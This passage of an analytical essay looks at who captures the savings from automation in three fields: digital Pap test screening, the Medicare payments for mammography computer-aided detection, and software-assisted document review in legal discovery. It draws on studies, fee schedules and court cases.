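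The workload rule for Genius lets a cytologist review more cases than the rule for the older imager. Each digital review counts as half a slide, and checking the glass slide adds a full one. The older imager's rule is similar, but a suspicious field sends the screener through the entire slide, which happened 22 percent of the time in the trial. With Genius, the cytologist can look around the digital image without adding to the count. In the FDA's example, a cytologist reviews 186 cases, checks six of them on glass as well, and reaches a count of 99. With the trial's mix, the older imager's limit was about 139 cases. The practical ceiling has therefore risen by about a third, while the legal limit remains 100.

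Hologic's product page, *Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, advertises the half-slide count, review times about 50 percent shorter, and the prospect of "volume increases and new business potential" for the laboratory.

The best evidence on actual savings comes from two studies at ProPath, a large commercial laboratory in Dallas. Both had Hologic employees among their co-authors. In the first, Murphy and colleagues had two pairs of cytologists and pathologists read the same 1,500 cases with both systems. The cytologists' average review time fell from 133 seconds to 65. They also sent 247 cases to the pathologists instead of 153, but each pathologist review was shorter, so total pathologist time hardly changed.

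The second study, *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), compared the laboratory's routine work before and after it adopted Genius in August 2024. Daily volume stayed at about 750 cases, while the number of cytologists reading them fell from 10.4 to 8.1. The number of cases each cytologist read per day rose 27 percent, from 74.5 to 94.7. That is much less than the halving of review time would suggest, presumably because looking at cells is only part of the job.

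The averages combine two groups of staff with very different gains. Four newer cytologists, who did only Genius screening, went from 45–68 cases a day to 87–123. Four experienced colleagues, who also had manual duties, improved by only 5 to 17 percent. The newer group would surely have got faster on the old system too, as Weatherhead and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the gain is ordinary learning. The study had no comparison laboratory, and staffing may have changed for other reasons.

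If the 27 percent holds, the time per case falls from about 6.4 minutes to 5.1, saving roughly 60 cents to $1.40 at the same range of wages. Who gets that saving depends first on the fee. The billing code for imaged slides covers any automated screening followed by manual review, so its wording fits Genius too. Laboratories still use the code for other systems. Quest Diagnostics' *CPT Code Changes 2026*, for example, lists it for imaged SurePath tests, the main rival to ThinPrep. If laboratories bill Genius tests the same way, the payer still pays $26.61, and Hologic and the laboratory divide the saving. On labour costs alone, a laboratory would have no reason to pay Hologic more than about $1.40 a slide above the cost of its old imager. A laboratory that couldn't hire and was turning work away might pay much more.

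The payer's total bill may go up, because a Pap test that needs a physician's interpretation incurs a second fee, $21.36 in the Arkansas table. At ProPath, the share of cases with an abnormal diagnosis rose from 4.9 percent to 6.4 percent after the switch, which adds about 32 cents to the average cost of a test. Pathologists' reviews rose from 14 per hundred cases to 19, and if all the additional reviews were billable, the increase would be about a dollar per test, in the same range as the labour saved. Some of the women with the additional abnormal diagnoses will have had disease that the older system would have missed, but Weatherhead and colleagues did not check these diagnoses against biopsies, so they can't say how many.

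Other laboratories are following. BioReference Health, a commercial laboratory in New Jersey, began reviewing some of its ThinPrep tests with Genius on 10 April 2026. According to the company's *April Client Update* (2026), each of those results carries a comment telling the doctor that the laboratory used AI-assisted screening.

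## Billing for computer-aided detection in mammography, 1998 to 2018

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a medical image for a radiologist to check. It added a step to reading a mammogram, whereas the Pap smear imagers shortened the time a screener spent on most slides. Medicare nevertheless paid extra for CAD from 2001 to 2016. Because CAD saved no time, the money that vendors and medical practices made from it came from payers.

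### Reading, marking, reading again

The FDA approved the first CAD system for mammography in the summer of 1998 (Diagnostic Imaging, *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation*, 1998). R2 Technology, a small California company, made the system. Most mammograms were still on film, so an employee had to run each one through a digitiser. The software then looked for masses and tiny calcium deposits, both possible signs of cancer, and marked them on a copy of the image.

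Radiologists were supposed to read the mammogram unaided, then call up the software's marks and look again at each marked spot before deciding whether to recall the woman for more tests (Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker, *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, 2019). The order matters because the software misses some cancers, and a radiologist should not dismiss a worrying spot just because it is unmarked.

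Most CAD marks are false. Group Health Research Institute, a Seattle centre whose scientists later studied CAD, estimates that the software makes around three false marks per examination. Screening finds about four cancers per 1,000 women, so radiologists had to dismiss some 750 false marks for every cancer they found. If each mark takes ten seconds to dismiss, three marks add half a minute to each mammogram.

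In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, so CAD could in principle have replaced one of them. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* reported a trial of this use among 31,057 women in England. One reader with CAD found almost as many cancers as two readers without it, but recalled slightly more women. American practices usually had only one reader, so there was no second reader for CAD to replace.

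Computer-aided detection (CAD) software sold far better in the United States than in Europe. In early 2001 R2 had about 200 systems installed in the United States and had sold 10 in Europe, mostly to research sites, according to *R2 lays plans to enter European mammography CAD market*. Fifteen years later its main rival, iCAD, still described its European sales as historically lower. European buyers may have had other reasons for holding back, but a screening programme that bought CAD had to recover the price by saving radiologists' time, while an American practice could bill for using it.

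R2 marketed the product on accuracy. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 sticks to high road in marketing CAD device* (2001), radiologists were missing about one cancer in five, and published studies suggested that CAD could raise the number detected by up to 20.5 percent. Missed breast cancers were also the most common reason for malpractice suits in the country, with judgments averaging $300,000. The chairman of one national malpractice insurer wrote that the prospect of fewer suits was another reason to evaluate CAD. R2's chief executive, Michael Klein, said the company kept this argument out of its advertising because it did not want to "add fear to the equation".

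### Fifteen dollars from Congress

In December 2000, in the last hours of its session, Congress passed a spending bill that required Medicare to pay an extra $15 when a practice converted a film mammogram to a digital image and used software to check it for problem areas. Barnes (2000) pointed out in *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography* that only R2 had an approved product that fitted this description.

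Manufacturers had lobbied for the payment. Joshua Fenton, a family physician at the University of California, Davis, who became a persistent critic of CAD, examined its spread with colleagues in 2010 and concluded that manufacturers had seen Medicare coverage as critical to their early marketing, according to Health Imaging's *AIM*. MD+DI's *Do Unproven CAD Tools Get the Benefit of Reimbursement?* (2010) names R2 as the company that lobbied. A summary of the law prepared for the device industry, *The Medicare, Medicaid and SCHIP Benefits Improvement and Protection Act of 2000*, lists the provision among its "issues of importance".

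Fenton and colleagues also offer reasons why Congress agreed. Women named breast cancer as a top health concern, and politicians did not want to be seen denying them an advance in screening. Congress had also closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, so it had no independent body to ask about the evidence.

The evidence was thin for a test that millions of healthy women would undergo. The main study, published in *Radiology* in May 2000, collected more than 1,000 proven cancers from nearly 300,000 screening mammograms at 13 centres, according to R2's announcement, *R2 Technology highlights journal study* (2000). A collection of known cancers can show how often the software marks one, but not whether a busy radiologist will act on that mark when it is mixed with hundreds of false ones.

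The American College of Radiology, whose members stood to collect part of the $15, opposed the provision. It complained that "corporate interests, rather than scientific study" would decide what was medically appropriate. It also wanted Congress to raise mammography fees generally. In a preliminary study of seven large institutions, researchers had found that the institutions would break even only if Medicare tripled its payment. The 2001 limit for a screening mammogram was $69.23, so the CAD payment was a 22 percent increase, but only for practices that bought the machine.

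### Who collected the fee

*Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001), from the Health Care Financing Administration (soon renamed CMS), set out how payments would be divided from April 2001. The equipment owner received 68 percent of each payment as the technical component, and the radiologist received 32 percent as the professional component. Of the extra $15, the owner therefore received $10.20 and the radiologist $4.80. The usual patient share applied, so a Medicare patient or her supplementary insurer typically paid $3 of the $15.

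In 2002 CAD got its own billing code as an add-on to the mammogram. CMS did not let anyone bill it alone. The fee then rose to $19.13 in March 2003, according to *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003), by the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The technical component was now $15.82 and the professional component $3.31, so the equipment owner's part had grown from 68 percent to 83. (The article gives the 2002 fee as $17.14, but its own components add up to $17.74, which also fits the 7.8 percent increase it reports.)

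If a radiologist's time cost $150 to $200 an hour, $3.31 paid for 60 to 80 seconds. Spending half a minute checking marks would have left a small profit, but a few difficult marks would have used it up. The technical component was much more profitable. At $15.82 per mammogram, a practice that bought a $100,000 system needed about 6,300 mammograms to earn back the price. The average American facility performs around 4,600 a year, based on the national totals in iCAD's *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2016. If every payer matched Medicare's rate, that facility would break even after about 17 months, while a small clinic doing 2,000 a year would need more than three years.

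The price of CAD is disputed. Fenton and colleagues put the cost of installing it at more than $100,000. Mary Robinson, iCAD's marketing director, told MD+DI in 2010 that the average system cost $50,000 or less, which would halve the break-even volume. Neither calculation includes staff or maintenance.

Some practices reported losing money on CAD. The Elizabeth Wende Breast Clinic in Rochester, New York, calculated that CAD cost it $19.71 a mammogram, while Medicare paid $18.19 and private insurers paid up to $21.74, according to *CMS looks to cut CAD reimbursement* (Bilodeau, 2006). At those rates, the clinic would need at least 43 percent of its patients on the best private rate to make a profit on CAD if the rest were on Medicare.

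But most of that $19.71 must have been a share of general overhead or doctors' time. The clinic read more than 80,000 mammograms a year and had one full-time employee digitising film. At $50,000 a year, that employee cost about 63 cents a mammogram. A $100,000 system used for five years would add 25 cents, and several systems would add a dollar or two. Dropping CAD would have saved the clinic much less than it would have lost in fees. Stamatia Destounis, a radiologist there, said it would keep using CAD after a fee cut because the software helped find cancers. In the clinic's trial, adding CAD to its usual two readers had increased detection by 7 percent.

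The vendors did well for a time. R2 passed 1,000 installations in the United States and Canada in September 2003, according to *R2 nabs Alaska install, 1,000 mark for ImageChecker* (2003). In April 2006, Hologic (2006) announced that it would buy R2 for $220 million in shares, almost five times R2's yearly revenue of about $45 million. Hologic estimated that the mammography CAD industry had taken in about $100 million in 2005. iCAD's revenue that year was $19.8 million. In 2006 it was $19.7 million, and the company was still losing money, including $1.4 million in the last quarter, according to *iCAD sales rise, losses fall in Q4*.

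By a rough estimate, vendors received at most two fifths of American spending on CAD. Equipment owners and radiologists collected the rest, out of which they paid their own staff. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (Rao et al., 2010) counted about 2.6 million Medicare mammograms with CAD in 2004. At roughly $19 per mammogram, CAD cost Medicare and its patients about $50 million. Medicare covers around a fifth of American mammograms. If the rest had CAD as often and at the same price, total spending was about $260 million a year. The vendors' $100 million is two fifths of that, and some of it came from abroad.

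### Use rose while the fee fell

Estimates from Medicare claims put CAD's share of screening mammograms at 3.5 to 4.8 percent in 2001. The higher figure comes from Fenton and colleagues, who studied women aged 68 to 89 and found that the share had reached 26.9 percent by 2003. The table shows the share from then on. Its first four rows cover Medicare patients, and the last covers all American mammograms.

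| Year | Medicare's payment per use | Share of screening mammograms with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $15.00 | 3.5–4.8% |
| 2003 | $19.13 | 26.9% |
| 2008 | $16.50 | 74% |
| 2009–10 | about $12 (2010) | 79.7% (2009) |
| 2015 | about $7 | over 90% |

The fee may explain only part of this growth. R2 took almost three years to install 200 systems before Medicare began paying, and passed 1,000 in the two and a half years afterwards. But digital mammography was spreading at the same time, and it made CAD much easier to use because nobody had to digitise film. New medical devices also often start slowly. Without a comparison group of American practices that couldn't bill for CAD, these causes can't be separated cleanly.

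In 2008, private offices used CAD on 81 percent of Medicare screening mammograms and hospitals on 70 percent, according to Rao and colleagues. Ownership may explain some of the difference. Private radiologists who own their machines collect both parts of the fee. In a hospital, the radiologist who reviews the marks often gets only the small professional part, and so may be less enthusiastic about CAD. However, the hospital still had the larger part to gain, and Rao and colleagues call the differences "not great". They attribute the overall growth in CAD use to radiologists' desire to find more cancers.

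The fall in the fee after 2003 did little to slow adoption. In an editorial quoted by Yee (2011) in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, Donald Berry, a statistician at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, gave several reasons for CAD's popularity: manufacturers built it into digital mammography equipment, Medicare paid for it, and radiologists found the marks comforting and might be able to cite them, or their absence, as a defence in a malpractice suit. The payment mattered most when a practice was deciding whether to spend $100,000 on a system, because once it owned one, even a $7 fee exceeded the cost of running it.

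### What happened to accuracy

Fenton and colleagues published the first large study of CAD in ordinary practice in April 2007. They followed 222,135 women, who had 429,345 mammograms between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington state. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during those years, so they could compare each one before and after adoption, with the other 36 as controls.

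At the seven facilities, specificity (the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared) fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent, and biopsies rose by almost 20 percent. Sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) rose from 80 to 84 percent, but that could have been due to chance. Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20. *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (Ridley, 2007) reports these figures and the replies to the study.

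According to the National Cancer Institute's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), Fenton and colleagues estimated that CAD led to 156 unnecessary recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies for each additional woman diagnosed. They seem to have treated the gain in sensitivity as real. A 3-point fall in specificity means about 30 extra false alarms per 1,000 women. Radiologists actually found 0.05 extra cancers per 1,000, which works out to about 600 false alarms per extra cancer, though a number as small as 0.05 is very uncertain.

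Andy Smith of Hologic, which by then owned R2, told Ridley that "virtually none" of the conclusions had statistical significance. He was right about the possible benefits, but not about the drop in specificity or the additional biopsies, which were both far larger than chance would explain. Destounis made the better objection that the two groups of facilities were not alike, because the radiologists with CAD had less experience of mammography and their patients were at lower risk of cancer. Others said that the software was old or that the radiologists were still learning to use it. Fenton answered that the seven facilities had used CAD for 18 months on average, and that leaving out the first three months did not change the result.

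The most substantial dispute was about ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. CAD is good at marking the calcium deposits that often accompany DCIS, and detection of it rose by 34 percent after the facilities adopted the software. Stephen Feig, a radiologist at the University of California, Irvine, considered this a benefit because he thought most such cases would become invasive. Fenton replied that many might grow too slowly ever to cause harm, and that later mammograms could catch others in time. To settle this, researchers would have to track deaths for many years, not just detection rates.

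In 2011 Fenton and colleagues published another study, of 1.6 million mammograms taken between 1998 and 2006 at 90 facilities in seven states. Of these facilities, 25 adopted CAD and used it for an average of about 28 months. The harm was much smaller than in the first study. The recall rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent and specificity fell from 91.9 to 91.4 percent, according to NEJM Clinician. Sensitivity didn't change. Critics had asked for evidence on early detection, and the study found that CAD made no clear difference to the size of invasive tumours or to whether they had reached the lymph nodes.

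Radiologists at the facilities that adopted CAD found 2.8 invasive cancers per 1,000 mammograms before adoption and 2.3 after. The software may not explain the whole drop, because the comparison spans several years and repeated screening leaves fewer cancers to find.

The third large study, by Constance Lehman of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues in 2015, addressed the complaint about old film-based systems by examining more than 625,000 digital mammograms. At 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009, 271 radiologists read nearly half a million of them with CAD and almost 130,000 without. Radiologists found about four cancers per 1,000 women with or without CAD. CAD improved no measure of accuracy, though radiologists again found more DCIS with it.

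Lehman and colleagues then studied 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD. The radiologists caught 83 percent of cancers with it and nearly 90 percent without it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-tech mammogram tool doesn't boost cancer detection, study shows*. Lehman suspected that some had come to depend on CAD's marks and were missing suspicious spots it hadn't marked. Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill, but their patients may have differed between the two settings.

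Debra Monticciolo, who chaired the American College of Radiology's breast-imaging commission, told the newspaper that radiologists would not be very surprised. She said many of them disliked CAD and most "would not feel tremendously affected" by losing it. But Feig objected that DCIS is real cancer.

Three studies of everyday practice should have detected any improvement large enough to justify the fee. They do not rule out a small benefit, which earlier and more controlled studies had often found, and Fenton accepted that CAD might work better when radiologists follow the instructions.

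### The bill for false alarms

Lehman and colleagues put the national cost of CAD at $400 million a year. Diana Miglioretti, the paper's senior author, called this "likely a gross underestimate", because it used Medicare's rate of $7 and many private insurers paid three times as much. But at $7 each, using CAD on 90 percent of about 39 million mammograms a year would cost only about $250 million. The $400 million total implies an average payment of about $11, close to what Medicare paid in 2010. If Medicare paid $7 for a fifth of the examinations and private insurers paid $20 for the rest, the total would be about $610 million, so Miglioretti was probably right that the estimate was too low.

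Besides the fee, somebody has to pay for the additional recalls. A diagnostic mammogram, the more detailed kind that a recalled woman usually gets, cost Medicare an average of about $81 in 2000. Fenton's second study implies 5 additional recalls per 1,000 women, and his first implies about 30 additional false alarms. At those rates, follow-up mammograms would add between 40 cents and $2.40 per woman screened, before any ultrasound or biopsy.

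Insurers paid most of the cost of a recall. A Medicare patient without supplementary cover owed about $16 for the mammogram, lost time from work and had to wait to hear whether she had cancer. The practice usually earned money from the recall. The incentives were a problem even if radiologists did not recall women for profit, because the organisation that chose the software collected an extra fee for using it and could then bill for investigating its mistakes.

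Most terms in the identity from the first section now have numbers. The table uses an average facility that keeps its system for five years, or 23,000 mammograms. It assumes that a system costs $100,000 in 2003 and $50,000 in 2015, that checking takes half a minute at $3 a minute, and that digitising film costs $1 in staff time. The vendor's real cost per mammogram is k.

| Share per mammogram | Film, 2003 | Digital, 2015 |
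|---|---|---|
| Payer | −$19.13 | −$7.00 |
| Vendor | $4.35 − k | $2.17 − k |
| Radiologist on an hourly wage | $0 | $0 |
| Equipment owner and radiology practice | $12.28 | $3.33 |
| **Total gain** | **−$2.50 − k** | **−$1.50 − k** |

Of the $12.28 in 2003, the equipment owner kept $10.47 and the radiology practice $1.81. The 2015 column uses Medicare's rate. When a private insurer paid $20 instead, the practice side made $16.33, more than in 2003.

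The total, which leaves out any change in the quality of care, is negative because CAD used up time. Karla Kerlikowske of the University of California, San Francisco, drew on pooled studies more favourable to CAD than Fenton's and estimated that using it on 100,000 women would lead to 50 more cancer diagnoses, 1,190 more false positives and 80 biopsies of healthy women. At the 2003 fee, that is about $38,000 in CAD payments per additional cancer, plus about $2,000 for follow-up mammograms. If an earlier diagnosis is worth $40,000, as some people would think, payers may have got their money's worth. If Lehman and colleagues are right that CAD found no more invasive cancer, the payers' loss is larger than the table shows, because it also includes the recalls and perhaps some missed tumours.

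### The end of the separate fee

Medicare first cut the payment in 2007, because of a general revision of practice expenses rather than any finding about accuracy. It planned to reduce the technical component from $15.92 to $14.02 that year and to $7.20 by 2010. At $7.20 a mammogram, a $100,000 system would need almost 14,000 examinations to pay for itself. CMS's *Changes for Payment for Imaging Services Under the Physician Fee Schedule* (2006) explains that the revision used cost data supplied by physician groups. When advocates for women's health objected, CMS replied that the revision did not target women's services and that patients also overpay when Medicare does.

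The evidence against CAD had little effect on payment for years. After Lehman's study, Fenton called on Congress to rescind the benefit it had created in 2000, and CMS said it was reviewing the findings. Group Health in Seattle, which paid for about 45,000 mammograms a year, responded most quickly. It was an insurer that also ran its own clinics, so it gained nothing by paying itself a fee for CAD. Its medical director for specialty care, Marc Mora, said it was likely to stop paying for CAD.

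The separate fee for CAD ended in January 2017, when the American Medical Association removed the CAD codes from its coding manual and introduced mammography codes that include CAD "when performed". Medicare used its own codes with similar wording for a year and switched to the manual's in 2018. Coding committees routinely merge services that doctors almost always bill together, so CAD's near-universal use probably helped end its separate payment.

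Bundling removed the financial incentive to use CAD without returning all the money to payers. Medicare's 2017 fee schedule raised the work RVUs for a screening mammogram from 0.70 to 0.76, and the added 0.06 equaled the work RVUs previously assigned to a CAD reading. Medicare therefore kept paying about $2 for the radiologist's time with CAD, but now paid it whether or not the radiologist used CAD.

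CAD use after that is hard to measure precisely because the billing record that had tracked it since 2001 no longer existed, but there is no sign that it collapsed. In its *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2018, iCAD still called CAD the American standard of care for ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. iCAD is a vendor with an interest in that description, but a later review, *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, also reports that radiologists read most US screening mammograms with CAD. Practices already owned the software, and turning it off would have saved them little except the time spent on false marks.

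Vendors found it harder to sell new systems. iCAD's revenue from digital and MRI CAD had already fallen from $11.2 million in 2015 to $8.7 million in 2016, the year before bundling. Practices were moving to tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography that produces many more images per patient and takes longer to read. iCAD did not yet have a tomosynthesis product approved in the United States. When it released a newer AI system for tomosynthesis in 2018, it advertised better detection, as before, and a 52.7 percent cut in average reading time.

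## Legal document review, 2000 to 2022

Before an American civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. The side that receives a demand usually pays to find, read and hand over the documents. Its lawyers look for documents that fall within the demand and hold back any that are privileged, such as confidential legal advice. Once companies moved to email, a single dispute could involve millions of files.

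Software that sorts these files can save a much larger share of professional time than the Pap smear imagers did, and mammography CAD saved none. Lawyers traditionally charge by the hour, so no fee schedule keeps the price from falling when the hours fall. The client should therefore receive most of the saving, based on the accounting in the first section.

### Why review cost so much

In *Where the Money Goes* (2012), Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras of RAND, a non-profit research organisation, studied what companies spend on discovery. Eight very large companies provided usable figures for 57 cases. In a typical case, review (having people read the documents) accounted for 73 percent of the cost of producing electronic documents. Processing, which includes removing duplicates and converting files, accounted for 19 percent, and collecting the files accounted for 8 percent. Outside law firms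 received about 70 percent of the money and vendors 26 percent.

The companies volunteered and chose the cases themselves, so these shares may not hold for other companies, let alone for small lawsuits. They also exclude the cost of preserving files in case someone sues. Some of the companies believed they spent more on preservation than on producing documents, but most had never measured it.

Reading faster could not reduce the cost much. The most optimistic claim RAND found was 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each, which is enough time for a trained speed reader to skim about 600 words and understand half of them. Accuracy was already poor at ordinary speeds. In one study that RAND cites, seven teams of attorneys with the same training and instructions judged the same 28,000 documents, grouped into 12,000 families. One team called 23 percent of the families relevant, and another called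 54 percent relevant.

### From the client to the contract attorney

The other way to save money was to pay the readers less. Many firms stopped using their own junior lawyers for the first reading and brought in contract attorneys, who are qualified lawyers hired by a staffing agency for a single project. The client pays the law firm, the firm pays the agency, and the agency pays the attorney.

Two overtime lawsuits made some document reviewers' pay public. David Lola reviewed documents for the law firm Skadden for fifteen months from April 2012, through an agency called Tower Legal Staffing. He earned $25 an hour and worked 45 to 55 hours a week, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Lola v. Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom* (Pooler 2015). William Henig earned $35 an hour on a project for Quinn Emanuel in 2012. His agency had advertised weeks of 57 to 60 hours, but he worked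 297 hours in about nine weeks, an average of 34 a week. He reviewed 12,938 documents in that time, according to *Henig v. Quinn Emanuel Urquhart & Sullivan, LLP* (Abrams 2015), which works out to about 44 documents an hour and 80 cents in wages per document.

Landow Aviation, a defendant in a dispute over collapsed aircraft hangars near Washington, told the court that reading two million documents would take 20,000 hours and cost $2 million, or $100 an hour, even at "modest contract review rates" (Landow Aviation's *Memorandum in Support of Motion for Protective Order*). If the reviewers on such a project earned $25 to $35 an hour, they received 25% to 35% of what the client paid. The rest went to the agency and the law firm, which also had to cover office space, computers and supervision.

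The comparison is rough because the three figures come from different projects and Landow was trying to show that manual review was expensive. The Lola opinion does not say what Tower charged Skadden or what Skadden charged its client, so it can't show how the two firms divided the difference.

The firm's profit depended partly on whether it billed a contract attorney's time as legal fees or as an expense. In Formal Opinion 00-420, the American Bar Association (ABA), whose model ethics rules most states follow in some form, allowed a firm that billed the time as legal fees to add a surcharge without telling the client. A firm that billed it as an expense could recover only what it had paid, plus costs directly associated with the work. According to a summary by Spahn (2000), the ABA reasoned that a client who pays a legal fee expects the firm to have supervised the work. Spahn also notes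 that some states and courts require more disclosure.

Suppose the agency charges the firm $45 an hour, and office space and supervision cost the firm another $10. The firm can bill the client $55 for the hour as an expense, or bill it as a $100 fee and make a $45 profit.

The American Bar Association extended this approach to outsourced work in Opinion 08-451, *Lawyer's Obligations When Outsourcing Legal and Nonlegal Support Services* (2008), which leaves the hiring lawyer responsible for the quality of the work. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, a firm could still add a surcharge without notice if the total fee was reasonable. The Oregon State Bar read the opinion more narrowly, as allowing only a markup that reflects overhead. A firm that sends documents to reviewers overseas may have almost no overhead to pass on.

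State rules also changed over time. Above the Law's *Best and Not So Best Practices for Billing Clients for Contract Attorney* (2017) names Texas and Maryland as states that forbid markups. But the Maryland State Bar Association's *Ethics Hotline & Opinions* shows that its ethics committee had replaced a 1992 ban with a test of whether the amount billed was reasonable. Some firms gave up the markup voluntarily. Susman Godfrey, a large litigation firm, told clients what the temporary attorneys cost and charged that amount.

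These rules gave firms a reason to prefer human reviewers to software. A firm could mark up a reviewer's hour as a legal fee, but if it passed on a vendor's charge as an expense, it could generally recover only the cost.

### How the software ranks documents

Technology-assisted review, also called predictive coding, works much like a spam filter. Products differ, but a typical review goes as follows.

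1. A lawyer who knows the case reads a first batch of documents, often called a seed set, and marks each one relevant or not.
2. The software learns which words and combinations of words distinguish the two groups, then predicts how the lawyer will mark the next batch. The lawyer corrects it, and they repeat this until the predictions stop improving.
3. The software gives every document in the collection a score and ranks them all.
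4. The legal team chooses a cutoff. Reviewers usually read everything above it, checking for relevance and privilege, and leave most of the rest unread.
5. A lawyer reads a random sample from below the cutoff to estimate how many relevant documents the software missed.

Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the process finds, and precision is the share of selected documents that are relevant. Lowering the cutoff raises recall but usually lowers precision, so reviewers must read more irrelevant documents. According to *Humans Against the Machines* (Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues, 2020), recall of 75 to 80 percent is typically enough to answer a discovery request.

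Contract attorneys reading 50 documents an hour would need 20,000 hours to read a collection of one million documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. At Landow's rate of $100 an hour, the client would pay $2 million.

Now suppose a senior lawyer trains the software on 3,000 documents, and the team sets a cutoff that gives 75 percent recall and 75 percent precision. The software selects 100,000 documents, and 75,000 of them are relevant. Contract attorneys read those 100,000 in 2,000 hours.

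The other 900,000 documents contain 25,000 relevant ones, though nobody knows the number yet. To estimate it, the senior lawyer reads a random sample of 2,400 and finds 67 relevant, or 2.8 percent. That rate implies about 25,000 missed documents, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 19,000 to 31,000, so estimated recall is between 71 and 80 percent. If the senior lawyer costs the client $400 an hour and the vendor charges $100,000, the two methods compare as follows.

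| | Read one by one | With ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Documents read by contract attorneys | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Contract attorneys' hours | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Senior lawyer's hours | 0 | 108 |
| Client's bill | $2,000,000 | $343,200 |

The bill falls by 83 percent, but the saving depends heavily on how many documents are relevant. If 300,000 of the million were relevant and the software were equally accurate, the attorneys would have to read 300,000 documents and the bill would be about $743,000.

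### Did it work as well as reading?

*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) convinced many lawyers of the claim in its title. Maura Grossman was a lawyer at Wachtell Lipton, and Gordon Cormack was a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo. They used data from a 2009 research exercise sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which eleven teams searched 836,165 documents from the collapsed energy company Enron. Each search had a topic, such as the destruction of documents or gambling on football.

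Grossman and Cormack compared two teams' results on five topics with the judgments of law students and professional reviewers who had read samples of the same collection. One team was Cormack's own at Waterloo, and the other was from the company H5. A senior expert on each topic settled any disagreements that the teams appealed.

On average, the technology-assisted reviews found 76.7 percent of the relevant documents, compared with an estimated 59.3 percent for manual review, but the difference was not statistically significant. Precision was significantly higher in the assisted reviews, at 84.7 percent compared with 31.7 percent. The Waterloo team read about 14,400 documents per topic, which took around 30 hours. Reading the whole collection at Henig's pace would have taken about 19,000 hours.

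The gap in average recall came mostly from two of the five topics, where professional reviewers found only 25 and 37 percent of the relevant documents. On the other three, the two methods had similar recall. Many of the reviewers' mistakes were careless. One reviewer looking for material about football marked as irrelevant a message asking a colleague to pay $80 in fantasy football dues.

Keeling and colleagues argued that lawyers and judges had read too much into Grossman and Cormack's comparison of software-assisted and manual review. Grossman and Cormack had deliberately picked the two teams most likely to do well. Across all 24 searches in the exercise, average recall was 41.4 percent, lower than the manual reviewers' 59.3 percent. People on the chosen teams had also checked the software's selections, which contributed to the high precision. Only the software teams could appeal decisions,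 and they won about 90 percent of their appeals. The expert who ruled on each appeal knew which side it would help.

These are good objections to the claim that software beats lawyers, but the 41.4 percent average is also unfair because it includes four searches on a topic that Grossman and Cormack did not use, each of which found less than 8 percent of the relevant documents. Without them the average is 49 percent, still below the figure for manual review. A client in 2009 might well have got worse results from an average team than from manual review, but would probably have done at least as well with one of the best.

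Keeling and colleagues also tested software and people together on a real case with more than 10 million documents. They set the software's cutoff to capture 75 percent of the relevant documents, and about 81 percent of the documents above it were relevant. Reviewers then read these documents and removed the ones they thought irrelevant. The paper reports that 96.4 percent of the remaining documents were relevant, but its counts suggest about 89 percent. At 81 percent, a sample of 1,602 documents above the cutoff should contain about 1,293 relevant ones. The reviewers rejected 218, including 57 that experts considered relevant, which leaves roughly 1,236 relevant documents among the 1,384 they kept.

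The reviewers' work therefore helped, but it was expensive. Keeling and colleagues say the reviewers removed more than 700,000 documents, which implies that they read at least four million. The software let them skip perhaps half of the collection, far less than the nine tenths in the example above.

Both sides had interests in the outcome. Cormack was assessing his own team. Keeling was a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, and his co-authors worked for AT&T, which pays for discovery, and for a consulting firm that sells discovery services. Keeling and his co-authors agreed with Grossman and Cormack that the software can cut costs, and reported using it in almost all their own cases.

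### Permission from the courts

When RAND finished its research at the end of 2011, none of the eight companies it studied used technology-assisted review to decide which documents to produce, and it found no publicised case of anyone doing so. No judge had approved or rejected the method. A lawyer who used it and missed an important document, or handed over a privileged one, would have had to defend a method that nobody else seemed to be using.

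That changed in 2012 with Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe, a sex discrimination suit against an advertising company that had about three million emails to search. Both sides accepted the software in principle but disagreed about how to use it. The company wanted to train it for seven rounds and then review only the 40,000 highest-ranked emails. Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved the method but declined to set the cutoff in advance because nobody yet knew how many relevant emails ranked below it. Peck relied heavily on an article by Grossman and Cormack, in which they thank him for comments on a draft. Their *Selected Court Citations* quotes his view that a review method should improve recall and precision at a cost proportionate to the value of the case.

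Landow's opponents also objected to the software, but in April 2012 a Virginia judge let the company use it. Other courts followed, though judges generally left the choice to the party producing the documents. In Hyles v. New York City (2016), Peck himself refused to force the city to use technology-assisted review, even though he thought it would be the better method.

### Why adoption stayed slow

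Landow's brief estimated that the software method would cost about a hundredth as much as reading everything. That estimate covered only the sorting, and people still had to read the documents the software selected. In the example above, the client's bill falls to about a sixth of what it was.

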